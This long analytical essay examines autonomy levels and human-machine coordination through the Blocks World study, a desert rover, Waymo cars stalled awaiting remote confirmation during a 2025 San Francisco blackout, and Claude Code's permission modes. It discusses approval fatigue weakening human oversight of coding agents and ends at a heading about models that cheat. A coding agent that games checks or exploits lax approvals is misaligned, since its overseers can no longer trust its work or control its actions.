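The dispute remained open in 2025. Work on adaptive automation in factories still cited the trade-off as established, while Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, described earlier findings on partly automated cars as mixed, even on whether the driver's mental workload differs from that of ordinary driving. Ordered levels are nevertheless the usual way to describe driving automation, and people have begun to write new ones for AI agents. Buyers and regulators need short labels, which can be useful without predicting how anyone will perform.

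### Human control as a separate axis

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, also considers one-dimensional levels misleading, but his two dimensions differ from IHMC's. His diagram has one axis for computer automation and another for human control. On a single scale, more automation has to mean less human control. Shneiderman holds that a good design can have plenty of both. A digital camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure, while the photographer composes the picture and can override the settings.

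Shneiderman's axes look like IHMC's with one reversed, since computer automation resembles self-sufficiency and human control is roughly the opposite of self-directedness. If the match were exact, their advice would conflict. Shneiderman prefers high automation with high human control, which would correspond to capable machines with little freedom, the corner IHMC labels under-reliance. IHMC's diagonal would lead to high automation with little human control, which Shneiderman associates with devices such as airbags, where a person has no time to act.

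The conflict is smaller than it looks, because having control over a machine is different from using that control. The photographer can take over at any moment but usually relies on the camera to focus by itself, so this is not under-reliance. IHMC recommends that machines that are both capable and free also be understandable and responsive to direction, which Shneiderman would count as human control.

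The other difference is that computer automation is how much a machine does, while self-sufficiency also depends on how well the machine does it. The thermostat is as automated in Antarctica as it was in the living room, but it may no longer work. Shneiderman warns against excessive automation, but how much is excessive depends on how good the machine is, which neither of his axes measures.

The underwater arm would do well on his diagram because its computer does all the task work and its operator has a say at every step. On IHMC's diagram, it might represent under-reliance if the operator's requests and approvals only delay a competent machine, or sensible caution if they prevent bad grips. To find out which, someone would have to record how often the arm chooses badly and how often the operator notices in time.

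## A blocks game and a desert rover: autonomy and the need to coordinate

The operator and the underwater arm will have to coordinate however the designer divides the work between them. IHMC's second claim is that this need grows as machines do more on their own. The group argued for this in 2010 and 2011, then tested it in 2012 with a computer game in which students collected coloured blocks alongside a software partner that never made a mistake. Before that, researchers outside the group had spent two years watching scientists work with a rover in the Atacama desert in Chile.

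### Why dividing the work creates more of it

The argument begins with what Klaus Christoffersen and David Woods called the substitution myth, the belief that a machine can take over a person's task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. Bradshaw and colleagues give the example of writing an essay on a computer instead of with a pencil. The computer speeds up parts of the job, but a power cut can stop the work, and the writer needs a different mix of skills. Similarly, someone who gives a chore to a household robot no longer does it but has to set the goal, monitor progress and correct the robot.

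Engineers can easily miss this if they think of automation as assigning each task to whichever party does it better. Johnson and colleagues quote James March and Herbert Simon, who studied organisations, as remarking that the assignment problem, taken literally, leaves no coordination problems. In joint activity those problems remain, because each party has to find out what the other has just done.

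Second, a new division of labour brings new dependencies, such as the guide dog's need for directions. Meeting that need can create another. To tell the dog when to turn, the owner has to know how far they have come, and may learn this from the dog's stops at each kerb. The owner then relies on the dog for information as well as for a safe path. Johnson and colleagues call such dependencies cascading. A cascade can be harmless, as it is here because the dog would stop at the kerb anyway, but a designer who adds a remedy should check what new needs it creates.

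The third step concerns what the partners can see. Someone who directs a machine one action at a time knows what it is doing because they just told it what to do. If the machine chooses its own next action, the person no longer knows what it is doing unless a designer provides a way to find out. The IHMC group calls the result *opacity*, meaning that team members cannot keep track of one another's state and actions well enough to work together effectively. Donald Norman, who studied the design of everyday technology, had complained of "silent automation" two decades earlier.

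This step is weaker than the other two. Giving orders is one way to know what a machine is doing, but the machine could also report what it has decided. Autonomy makes opacity likely if nobody does anything about it, but not inevitable.

### Observability, predictability and directability

In their 2014 article, Johnson and colleagues name three things that partners in joint activity need from each other.

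*Observability* means making the relevant parts of one's status visible to others, along with what one knows about the team, the task and the surroundings. *Predictability* means acting regularly enough that others can rely on one's actions when they plan their own. *Directability* means being open to influence, through commands or milder means such as suggestions and warnings.

Each of these also requires something of the partner. A status report helps only if the partner can interpret it, predictable behaviour helps only if the partner takes it into account, and accepting direction helps only if the partner can give it. The 2010 paper makes the same point about navigation. If people are to help a robot choose its route, its navigation software must be able to use their advice. Designers therefore can't leave coordination until the end and add it as a status display.

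A machine can be observable, predictable or directable without being the other two. A soda robot that shows its position on a live map but picks a new route every time is observable but hard to predict. Another that always takes the same route but shows its owner nothing is predictable but not observable. Either robot might not stop when told to, in which case it would not be directable.

Partners can stay informed by watching or by waiting for a signal. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a person waiting for an elevator, who can watch the doors or listen for the bell. Watching takes attention, while a bell has to be installed beforehand. The longer a machine works by itself, the more attention it takes to watch and the more useful a good signal becomes.

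The 2014 article advises designers to provide enough of all three qualities to support the work, but warns that too much information can be as big a problem as too little. A vacuum cleaner that announced every turn of its wheels would be highly observable, but its owner would soon ignore the announcements.

### From dependence to interdependence

The IHMC researchers also see a historical pattern in which machines develop from dependence to independence and then to interdependence. The 2011 article cites Stephen Covey's self-help book *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective People* for the idea that independence is not the highest stage. According to the 2010 paper, a person who could do everything alone but could not work with others would be "a useless pariah in ordinary society".

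Their main example is the progress of drones from stable flight to independent action and then to teamwork. Only the first two stages had happened by then. The third was a prediction, in a 2007 US Department of Defense roadmap, that different kinds of unmanned vehicles would soon operate together. In 2012 the group quoted the same roadmap's commitment to "greater autonomy" as an example of the conventional wisdom they were questioning. The roadmap is therefore poor evidence that drone developers had reached the limits of independence.

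The order of the stages is also open to doubt. The group holds that a machine needs some independence before it can be interdependent, since otherwise it is just a burden. Yet the 2014 article illustrates interdependence with a train, in which the engine supplies the power and the cargo car, which has no independence, supplies the space. The drones differ from the train because they and their operators can surprise each other, so they need to exchange information as well as share the work.

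A diagram in the 2010 paper is more useful than the sequence because it adds a third axis to self-sufficiency and self-directedness. This axis, called *support for interdependence*, represents how well a machine can coordinate with others, not how much it needs to. Johnson and colleagues divide it in two because a machine may be good at giving help and bad at accepting it. If this axis is independent of the other two, engineers can make a machine more capable and give it more freedom without improving its coordination. The 2012 experiment tested the effects of doing this.

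### Twenty-four students and a faultless partner

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, used a game called Blocks World for Teams. Coloured blocks are scattered at random through nine rooms, and the players have to bring certain colours to a drop zone in a set order. Each team consisted of a student and a software agent that took the student's commands, and each member moved its own figure around the building. They could not see each other, and each saw only the blocks in its current room.

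To rule out failures caused by over-trust, the experimenters programmed the agent to search efficiently and remember everything it had seen. It reported when it had finished a task and gave no other information. Its autonomy varied across four treatments.

| Treatment | What the student could tell the agent to do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Single actions, such as going to a room, entering it or picking up a block |
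| 2 | Short combinations, such as going to a room and entering it |
| 3 | Find a colour or deliver one; the agent decided where to search |
| 4 | Achieve the goal; the agent also decided whether to search or deliver |

The students could use only the commands for the treatment they were playing, so nobody could steer the treatment 4 agent step by step. To rank the treatments, the experimenters used Sheridan and Verplank's levels, which most of the same group had criticised a year earlier, together with *neglect tolerance*, the time a person can ignore a robot before it stops being productive. The ranking is more reliable here than it would be for most machines, because in each treatment the agent did everything it had done alone in the previous one, plus something more. In treatment 4 it could finish the whole game alone, so its neglect tolerance was infinite.

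The participants were 24 students at Delft University of Technology, aged 19 to 39. They practised until they were proficient, played each of the four treatments once and then ranked them.

The experimenters predicted that as the agent's autonomy rose, the burden of managing it would fall and opacity would increase. Both predictions held. They analysed the rankings with a Friedman test, which measures how far the treatments' average ranks differ. If the treatments made no difference, the statistic would exceed 7.815 only 5 per cent of the time. It was 34.225 for burden and 49.700 for opacity. The students also gave fewer commands as autonomy rose.

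These statistics also indicate how closely the students agreed. With 24 students ranking four treatments, the maximum is 24 × 3 = 72, reached only if everyone gives the same ranking. Dividing each statistic by 72 puts agreement on a scale from 0 to 1, giving 0.48 for burden and 0.69 for opacity. The students agreed more about which treatments made them lose track of their partner than about which saved them work.

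The evidence on performance is weaker. Johnson and colleagues had expected more autonomy to help up to a point and then hurt. Average completion times followed this pattern, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.20); chance alone would produce differences at least this large about one time in five. Completion times varied by roughly 160 seconds from game to game, while an error might add only 30 seconds.

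Johnson and colleagues add that for 83 per cent of the students (20 of 24), the most autonomous agent, used in treatment 4, did not produce the fastest game. This is weak evidence against treatment 4. If all four treatments were equally fast, we would expect 75 per cent of students to do best in one of the other three, and 20 or more of the 24 would do so by chance about a quarter of the time.

Errors provide better evidence of trouble. The students lost ten boxes, by dropping them in a hallway or delivering them in the wrong order. Five of these losses occurred in treatment 4 and three in treatment 1. Johnson and colleagues attribute the losses in treatment 1 to overwork and those in treatment 4 to opacity, since treatment 4 was the least demanding. Ten lost boxes in 96 games is little evidence, however. If each loss were equally likely to occur in any treatment, five or more would occur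 in treatment 4 about 8 per cent of the time.

The agent also blocked its partner from entering a room more often in treatment 4 than in any other. This is an indirect measure of poor coordination, because waiting outside a door is sometimes the best move, but the difference was large. In the same treatment, the two players wasted time holding blocks of the same colour when each delivery needed a different one. This hardly ever happened in the other treatments, where the agent could not choose which colour to fetch.

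The agent spent much less time idle as its autonomy rose, and was least idle in treatment 4, yet the number of rooms entered and boxes delivered stayed about the same. The students preferred treatment 3. When asked which team had performed best, 63 per cent chose treatment 3 and 17 per cent chose treatment 4, and they also ranked the treatment 3 agent first among those they would like to play with again. Their reasons included shared information, predictability and the combination "automatic, but still have control". One student called the treatment 3 agent the cleverest, although the treatment 4 agent could do more. Another praised the low burden of treatment 3, although treatment 4 required fewer commands. Johnson and colleagues suggest that people may feel burdens other than giving orders, and trying to guess what a silent partner is doing could well be one.

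### Three readings of the claim

The experimenters deliberately gave the two players no help in coordinating except reports of finished tasks. They argue, reasonably, that many real systems are just as opaque, but this choice limits what the game can show. Two players who cannot see or talk to each other will get in each other's way if both choose their own moves. An agent that announced which colour it was going for would probably have prevented most of the duplicated carrying, but no treatment included one.

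Ability and freedom also rose together between treatments 3 and 4, when the agent gained both the ability to choose its next job and the authority to do so without asking. The experimenters could have separated the two by adding an agent with the same ability but less freedom, which would choose a block, tell the student and wait a few seconds for an objection. Freedom seems the more likely source of the trouble, because the agent's choices were sensible in themselves and caused problems only when they clashed with the student's.

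IHMC claims that more autonomous machines need better coordination, and whether the results support this depends on what it means. If it means that people and machines have to put more work into coordinating, the game is evidence against it, because the students gave fewer commands and felt less burdened.

Bradshaw and colleagues nevertheless describe coordination as a continuing burden of automation, because people have more activities to keep track of. They cite Woods and Erik Hollnagel's law of stretched systems, according to which people use whatever a new technology saves them to do more work, or to do it faster. This could not happen in the game, because each student had one partner and a fixed list of blocks. Suppose that a student's partner needs five commands instead of 30, and the student's employer responds by assigning eight partners. The student now gives 40 commands instead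 of 30. The building also holds nine players instead of two, so 36 pairs could meet in a doorway instead of one. The extra work comes from the employer's decision, which the partners' greater autonomy made possible.

A second meaning is that people need *a different kind* of coordination, and the game supports this better. In treatment 1 people had trouble giving enough orders, while in treatment 4 they had trouble knowing where the agent was and what it would do next.

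A pilot study in the 2010 paper gives some further support. Twelve people played the blocks game in teams of two to eight, with no software agents and no limits on talking. About 60 per cent of their communication was not essential, such as telling one another where a colour was or that somebody had picked up a block. As the required order of blocks became more complex, the players made more attempts to coordinate, and their talk shifted from who should do what to progress updates. But the study varied the task's difficulty, not the players' autonomy, and Johnson and colleagues considered it too early to draw firm conclusions.

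They also cite James Allen, who studied how people plan together with computers. Typical planning systems of the time supported only one kind of interaction, adding a new course of action. Allen found that this accounted for less than a quarter of the interactions. People used many of the others to summarise, clarify or discuss how to approach the problem. A system designed only to take orders would not support most of these uses.

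The third possible meaning is that coordination has *a higher price when it is missing*. This can be stated more exactly. Let P₁(a) be how well a team performs with good support for coordination when the machine has autonomy a, and let P₀(a) be how well it performs without that support. The price is then

C(a) = P₁(a) − P₀(a)

and the claim is that C rises with a. There is a good reason to expect it to be near zero in treatment 1. A student who has just told the agent to enter room 4 gains little from a message that it is entering room 4. In treatment 4 the same message would tell the student something new.

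The experimenters measured only P₀. Treatment 4 had more collisions, as one would expect if the performance lost without informative reports were growing, but this loss can't be calculated without P₁. A proper test would need eight conditions instead of four, so that each agent played both with and without informative reports. The Patriot shootdowns suggest that the loss can be very large. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, an order to get ready led to a launch because the officer who gave it had lost track of what the system was free to do.

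This third reading also best fits the 2012 article's own conclusion, where Johnson and colleagues write that more autonomy can eventually make performance worse when people neglect the conditions for managing interdependence. They also write that the ability to work with others becomes more important as interdependence grows. This claim is easier to accept, but it is about the activity rather than the machine's autonomy. Autonomy and interdependence need not grow together, because a machine's partner may be able to leave once the machine is more capable.

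### Misunderstandings in the Atacama desert

For evidence from real work, the IHMC group relies on *Autonomy and Common Ground in Human-Robot Interaction* (Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen, 2007), a two-year observational study of people collaborating with a remote rover. None of the three researchers belonged to the IHMC group. They studied *grounding*, the process by which partners reach a shared understanding, in this case of the rover's surroundings, plans and actions. The idea of grounding, like that of joint activity, comes from Herbert Clark.

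Stubbs and colleagues found that the obstacles to a shared understanding varied with the rover's level of autonomy. Some misunderstandings arose because the science team could not watch the rover carry out its commands in the desert. In a passage that Johnson and colleagues quote, the researchers judged that seeing it would have given the scientists enough context to resolve them. Other difficulties concerned why the rover had made certain decisions. As the rover became more autonomous, its lack of transparency became the biggest problem, according to the 2010 paper.

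Suppose the scientists ask for a picture of a rock and receive a picture of bare sand. If they specified every turn of the route, they need to know whether the wheels slipped or the camera pointed the wrong way. If the rover chose its own route and stopping place, they also need to know whether it stopped early to avoid a hazard, to save power or because it mistook something else for the rock. A better view of the desert would help them identify a wheel slip or a misdirected camera, but it might not show why the rover stopped early.

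The study therefore supports the view that autonomy changes the kind of coordination people need. It gives less support to the idea that they need more of it, because the biggest problem can change without the total number of problems increasing. If misunderstandings about context fell from ten to two while those about the rover's decisions stayed at four, decisions would become the biggest problem. The study also observed only one project, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of autonomy. Over two years, for example, the scientists may have become more experienced or started asking the rover to do harder things.

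In 2014 Johnson and colleagues redescribed the findings in their own terms. They classified the scientists' inability to see the rover as a lack of observability and their puzzlement about its decisions as a lack of predictability. They also noted that the scientists had no authority over the rover in situations where only it could perform certain actions, and they treated this as a lack of directability. The second match is loose, because understanding a decision is different from predicting it. Scientists might learn from experience that a rover always stops before a certain kind of slope and still not know why. They might also receive a full explanation of a stop that no one could have foreseen. A log of past decisions would help with explanation, while a forecast of the next few moves would help with prediction.

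*Using a Robot Proxy to Create Common Ground in Exploration Tasks* (Stubbs, Wettergreen and Nourbakhsh, 2008) later tested a remedy in an experiment. Users had a *robot proxy*, a program that stands in for the robot during planning and gives feedback before the robot carries out the plan. This lets users correct a mistake at once instead of waiting for the robot to return a useless picture. People who had the proxy performed an exploration task better and more efficiently, understood the robot's capabilities more accurately, and felt more strongly that they were working with it.

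This shows that giving people information about a robot can improve results, which the blocks game did not show. But Stubbs and colleagues were testing the proxy, not comparing robots with more and less autonomy, so their result doesn't show that feedback becomes more valuable as a robot decides more for itself, as the third reading requires.

### Machines that work better alone

Designers can also avoid the need for coordination. A fence around a factory robot keeps people out of its reach, so neither has to anticipate the other's movements. Besides such manufacturing jobs, Bradshaw and colleagues describe NASA's Remote Agent, software for directing uncrewed spacecraft far from Earth. Its designers made it operate without human involvement because signal delays would have kept anyone on Earth from responding in time to an urgent problem or an unexpected chance to do science.

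The blocks game could have been such a case. The treatment 4 agent could finish without help, and a doorway could be blocked in that treatment only if a student was standing outside. The 2012 article gives no completion times for the agent playing alone. If the agent was faster alone, the student would have done better to give the command and then stay out of the game.

Two players probably have an advantage, since they can search different rooms at once. Suppose the agent needs 20 minutes alone and a perfectly coordinated pair needs 10. The student's help then saves time as long as the two lose less than 10 minutes by getting in each other's way. With a slower student or narrower corridors, the agent might do better alone. Whether help is worthwhile therefore depends on the job, and can't be determined from the agent's autonomy alone.

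Bradshaw and colleagues reply that few important jobs are like this. They ask what could trouble a group with complex tasks and changing goals more than a colleague who does everything perfectly alone but cannot coordinate with anyone. In asking this, they assume that the work is shared, but people who fence off a robot want to keep its work separate from their own.

Fencing off a machine reduces the need for coordination but doesn't remove it. Somebody still has to deliver parts, change the robot's program when the product changes, and go in when it jams. These contacts are rarer and easier to plan than meeting a robot in a doorway. For most of the day, it doesn't matter if people can't tell what the robot is doing, as long as anyone who opens the gate can tell whether it is about to move.

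The design method that Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2014 allows for both kinds of machine. Designers break a job into subtasks, list what each one requires, and use a table to colour-code the party who might do it and any possible helpers.

| Colour | For the party doing the subtask | For a possible helper |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it alone | Could make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with full reliability | Could make it more reliable |
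| Orange | Has some ability, but not enough | Could supply what is missing |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

A robot that sometimes fails to recognise a coffee mug is rated yellow for that subtask, and a person who could confirm what it sees is rated yellow as a helper. If the robot can lift only 50 pounds, it is rated orange for anything heavier and needs someone to take part of the weight. If the robot is rated green for a subtask and everyone else is rated red, the robot should do it alone.

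The table also shows how the need for coordination changes as machines improve. When engineers make a robot more capable, its orange cells turn green and a hard dependency disappears. The helper's cell may stay green because two can still be faster than one, but that is only a soft dependency. In treatment 4 of the blocks game, the agent would get green for every subtask, and the student could help only by saving time. Greater ability by itself therefore tends to make coordination optional. The colours don't show whether the help is worth the messages it requires, so designers would have to estimate that separately.

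In 2010, Johnson and colleagues gave another reason to expect people to stay involved. A robot's work is normally meant to benefit people, so they will want to understand what it is doing and have a say in it, even when it doesn't need their skill. This reason would apply however much the robot improved. But it calls for less involvement than the close partnership that the IHMC group has in mind for care assistants and co-workers. A homeowner who wants a say in when the vacuum cleaner runs needs only a schedule and a stop button, and doesn't have to be in the room while it works.

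## Driverless taxis in a power cut

Johnson and colleagues used the Urban Challenge vehicles to show that whether a car counts as autonomous depends on its task and its situation. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers across whole cities, but a change in their situation can still stop them. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out many of San Francisco's traffic lights, and Waymo taxis stood at dark junctions waiting for a remote worker to reply.

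### Who drives, and under what conditions

Engineers and regulators usually describe driving automation by six levels from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. Its standard, J3016, concerns the *dynamic driving task*, which includes steering, controlling speed, and detecting and responding to other road users. Choosing the destination is not part of it. The latest revision, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), divides the task roughly like this:

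| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained driving | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Supervises all the time and intervenes when needed |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervises all the time and intervenes when needed |
| 3 | Drives, under defined conditions | Takes over after an alert or an evident malfunction |
| 4 | Drives, under defined conditions | Does not need to drive |
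| 5 | Drives wherever and whenever a human could | Does not need to drive |

Engineers call the defined conditions the *operational design domain*. The conditions might include certain streets, speeds and kinds of weather. Waymo's taxis are at level 4.

SAE's levels apply to whichever driving feature is switched on, not to the whole vehicle, which avoids one common misuse of the ten-level scale. They describe the role each party is supposed to play, even if it plays that role badly, so a feature's level doesn't show how well it drives. For example, a driver who stops watching the road at level 1 still has the role of driver.

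The standard also discourages the word "autonomous", though Waymo still calls its service fully autonomous. The previous edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), lists the word among deprecated terms, along with "self-driving", "unmanned" and "robotic". One of that edition's guiding principles is to avoid ambiguous terms or define them, and "autonomous" is ambiguous because it can mean either ability or freedom.

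The 2021 edition also introduced terms for two kinds of remote help, which Inside Autonomous Vehicles summarises. *Remote assistance* gives a driverless car information or advice when it meets a situation it can't handle alone, while *remote driving* takes over tasks such as steering and braking. At level 4 no human needs to drive, but a car may still need advice before it can continue, so it can be less self-sufficient than its level suggests.

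### The evening of 20 December

A substation fire cut off power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the electricity company's customers in the city (Fortune, 2025). Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. Sometimes the software also asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe and appropriate to cross, and the car waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days later, reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday.

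Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates its passenger service. Signals began to fail around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose well above normal. Answers took longer, and some cars waited at junctions for them. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m. and hurried to park the cars or return them to its depots.

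Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of the kind that the CPUC requires companies to report, an average of just under two per car. These stops last at least two minutes and leave the car unable to proceed without outside help. Some public accounts confused stops with cars and reported more than 1,500 stalled cars. In over 96 per cent of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest somebody had to retrieve the car.

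Waymo points out that not all of these stops happened at dark signals, since some cars were stuck in traffic. The company says that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car needed help. Even if all 1,593 stops had happened at dark signals, about 5,400 of the 7,000 crossings, or 77 per cent, would have involved no long wait. The number of requests is not public because Waymo treats their frequency as a trade secret.

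The minority of cars that got stuck were very visible to people on the street. Some stopped in the middle of a junction, forcing other drivers to swerve around them. Stanford CIS noted that robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis. A car at the back of such a jam can't move until somebody frees the one in front, so answering each car's request separately may not be enough to clear the jam.

### What the remote workers may do

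In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies about their remote staff. The replies, including letters from Aurora (2026), Tesla and Waymo, show that companies differ on where advice ends and driving begins.

Waymo's remote agents may respond to a car's requests for information, check whether it is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle. They may not steer or brake, and the car's software can reject a suggestion it classifies as unsafe. A specially trained team can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but by February it had used this tool only in training. Tesla lets its remote staff take control as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, lets its remote staff give only advice. It also designs its trucks to stay safe if nobody responds, for example by pulling off the freeway.

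Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the company's latest staffing figures. As of 17 February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half the agents work in the Philippines and half in the United States. Two weeks later, at a hearing in San Francisco, Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA).

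With 70 agents on duty around the clock and 400,000 rides a week, the service provides about 34 rides for each hour an agent works, far more than a taxi driver could complete in an hour. But this figure leaves out other workers, such as rider-support staff and the crews who retrieve stranded cars.

Waymo's title, "Advice, not control", accurately describes how a car crosses a junction, but agents can still affect whether it crosses. An agent can't make a car go. However, if the car is waiting for confirmation and no agent answers, it stays where it is, so a shortage of agents has the same effect as an order to halt.

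Fong's robot had only a soft dependency on people because it decided for itself if nobody answered, but a Waymo car waiting at a dark signal had a hard one. Aurora's trucks fall between the two because they can reach safety without an answer but might not finish the journey. Stopping is often the safe choice for a car that is unsure about the road ahead, though a car that stops in a junction shifts some of the risk to other people.

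### Unable to cross, or required to ask?

The cars lacked self-sufficiency if they could not judge a dark junction reliably, and self-directedness if they could but had to wait for permission. Waymo's statements support both explanations.

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" in its early days. It told Markey that a car may contact an agent even when its software could confidently proceed, and that cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before anyone replies. These statements suggest that the cars were competent and an old rule held them back. But Waymo also says the requests arise in ambiguous situations, where more context can help. And its record of 7,000 crossings comes from cars and agents working together, so it doesn't show how well the cars would have done alone.

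Knowing how often agents told a car not to cross would largely settle the question. If agents almost always confirmed what the software proposed, the checks added little except delay, but if agents often refused, the cars needed the checks. Markey asked how often remote sessions changed a car's driving plan, and Waymo declined to answer.

Waymo's remedies also affect both dimensions. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, which makes the cars more capable by giving them information they lacked. It also said it was revising the confirmation checks to suit its larger fleet, which sounds more like a change of permission. Waymo expects the cars to cross dark junctions "more decisively" as a result. That would be an improvement if the old checks were mostly unnecessary, but it could turn under-reliance into over-trust if they were preventing real mistakes. A blackout is a demanding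 test because police officers may be directing traffic at some junctions, and a car that treated such a junction as a four-way stop could drive against an officer's signal.

The number of cars matters too. Waymo says its checks worked in smaller outages. A rule that makes one car wait a few seconds does little harm and may prevent a crash. When hundreds of cars follow it on the same evening, they can block the streets, even though each car is as competent as before. As with Perseverance's tilt limit, the same restriction can be sensible or excessive depending on facts outside the machine. An operational design domain describes the roads and weather that a car can handle, but the performance of a car that has to request help also depends on how many others request it at the same time.

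Philip Koopman, a driverless-vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought the incident looked like an "operational management failure" in handling a surge of cars that all needed help at once, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. This seems right about the timing, since the cars coped for hours and got into difficulty when answers to their requests slowed down, but the management problem arose because the cars had to ask for help.

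### Forty-three cars to one person

This case gives mixed support to IHMC's second claim, that machines which do more on their own need better coordination with people. If the claim means that people have to do more coordinating for each machine, Waymo is a counterexample, because it needs far less than one remote agent per car and says that requests per mile have fallen as its software has improved.

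Relying on a small pool of agents also made the cars vulnerable as a group. Such a pool works well as long as cars need help at unrelated times. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 3,000 cars sends one request an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. On average, 25 agents are then busy. If the requests are independent, the standard deviation is about 5, so a pool of 70 will practically never run out.

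Suppose a blackout makes 800 of the cars send a request after every two minutes of driving. Keeping up would take about 180 agents. If the rest of the fleet still gets prompt answers, about 52 agents are left for the 800 cars, and each of those cars spends nearly six minutes at every stop. Planners who looked only at average demand on ordinary days would not predict these delays.

A human taxi driver might also have hesitated at a dark junction, and the blackout would have disrupted traffic even without robotaxis. But a thousand human drivers can each attend to their own car, whereas Waymo's cars had to share the attention of a few dozen people. This fits IHMC's claim if we read it as saying that missing coordination causes more problems as machines become more autonomous.

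Hiring enough agents for the worst evening of the year would be one solution, but most of them would usually have nothing to do. Waymo told the CPUC that it now has an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, so that it can act sooner. Its system for marking blackouts is also meant to reduce the number of requests. If this works, Waymo will have fixed a failure of coordination partly by letting the cars do more by themselves.

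### Police, firefighters and other drivers

Greater self-sufficiency would help other road users less. A four-way stop is a joint activity in which drivers watch one another to work out whose turn it is. A slide in the City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) described eye contact, simple gestures and on-the-spot conversation as much faster than the substitutes that driverless cars offer. A driver behind a stationary Waymo can see its hazard lights but can't tell whether it will move in two seconds or ten minutes.

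Firefighters had the most trouble. They can wave a human driver out of the way, but they have to phone Waymo to have one of its stalled cars moved. The city's head of emergency management testified that dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times during the blackout, The Voice of San Francisco reported. One call was on hold for 53 minutes.

According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered the emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. In its January filing, Waymo had said it could not speculate about first responders' experience, and had mentioned only two cars that responders moved by hand.

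In IHMC's terms, the cars were not directable by the people who most needed to direct them. Even a prompt answer doesn't always help, because remote operators are sometimes unable to move a stalled car, as the fire department's deputy chief of operations told the March hearing (KQED, *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026). This is a drawback of limiting remote staff to advice. Tesla justifies its low-speed remote driving by saying that staff can move a badly placed car without waiting for somebody to reach it. Waymo objects that remote driving is much more sensitive to connection delays. Delays matter less at walking pace, though, and Waymo seems to accept this, since it has a 2 mph tool of its own.

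City officials also wanted the cars to receive the city's "avoid the area" notices automatically, so that nobody would have to telephone to keep them away from an emergency. Waymo's program manager for incident response could not commit to that at the hearing. He said the company had improved its ability to add staff in a crisis, but gave no numbers. CPUC staff later wanted more detail on how Waymo would look after passengers during disruptions, and the company supplied it in May (CPUC, 2026).

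A state law passed in 2024 gave companies until 1 July 2026 to provide a telephone line on which first responders can reach a human operator within 30 seconds. The dispatcher in December had waited more than 50 minutes. Waymo attributed both the slow hotline and the slow answers to its cars to the surge in requests for remote assistance. Unnecessary requests from the cars may therefore have kept firefighters waiting too.

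## AI coding agents: ability, permission and review

Waymo decides when its cars must wait for a remote worker's answer, but people who use AI coding agents can decide for themselves when the agent must wait for a person's answer. They can change that setting with a keystroke while the agent is working.

A *coding agent* is a language model that a program connects to a computer's files and commands. The model only produces text. The program carries out the edits and commands the model writes, returns the results to the model, and repeats this until the model ends the task or something interrupts it. Anthropic, whose model planned two of Perseverance's drives, makes a coding agent called Claude Code. One Anthropic study covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

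### One model under two settings

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to repair a program that fails a test. The model runs the test, reads the error message, edits a file and runs the test again. In Manual mode, Claude Code waits for the developer's approval before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's documentation, bypassPermissions mode skips these prompts, so the whole sequence runs without a pause. The model, the tools and the broken program are the same in both modes, so the agent is equally self-sufficient at this task, but it is more self-directed in bypassPermissions mode.

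Other settings fall in between, such as one that approves certain file operations in advance. Users can also add rules for particular tools. According to Anthropic, a rule that denies a tool holds in every mode, including bypassPermissions. Such a rule is a negative authorization, like the household's ban on vacuuming after midnight.

Claude Code, not the model, enforces these rules. A developer who writes "leave the database alone" in the instructions affects what the model tries to do, but the program will still let it change the database. Only a rule or a change of mode withdraws that permission. IHMC intended policies to work this way. In the set model, instructions affect which of its achievable actions the agent chooses, without changing the set.

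Ability depends partly on permission here. If the repair takes 40 approvals and the developer needs 30 seconds for each, Manual mode adds 20 minutes. A rule against running tests would do more harm, because the model could edit the file but not check whether the edit worked. It would probably leave more faulty repairs, much as the vacuum gets stuck more often without its camera.

Manual mode may also restrict the agent less than it appears to. Users accept 93 per cent of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. At that rate, the developer would refuse about three of the 40 requests. The article also describes "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The percentage doesn't prove inattention, since a careful user would also accept 93 per cent if that many of the proposed actions were sensible. But if users trust the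 agent as the Patriot crews trusted their display, and approve harmful commands as readily as harmless ones, the agent has nearly as much freedom in Manual mode as it would without prompts.

### Measuring ability when the model cheats

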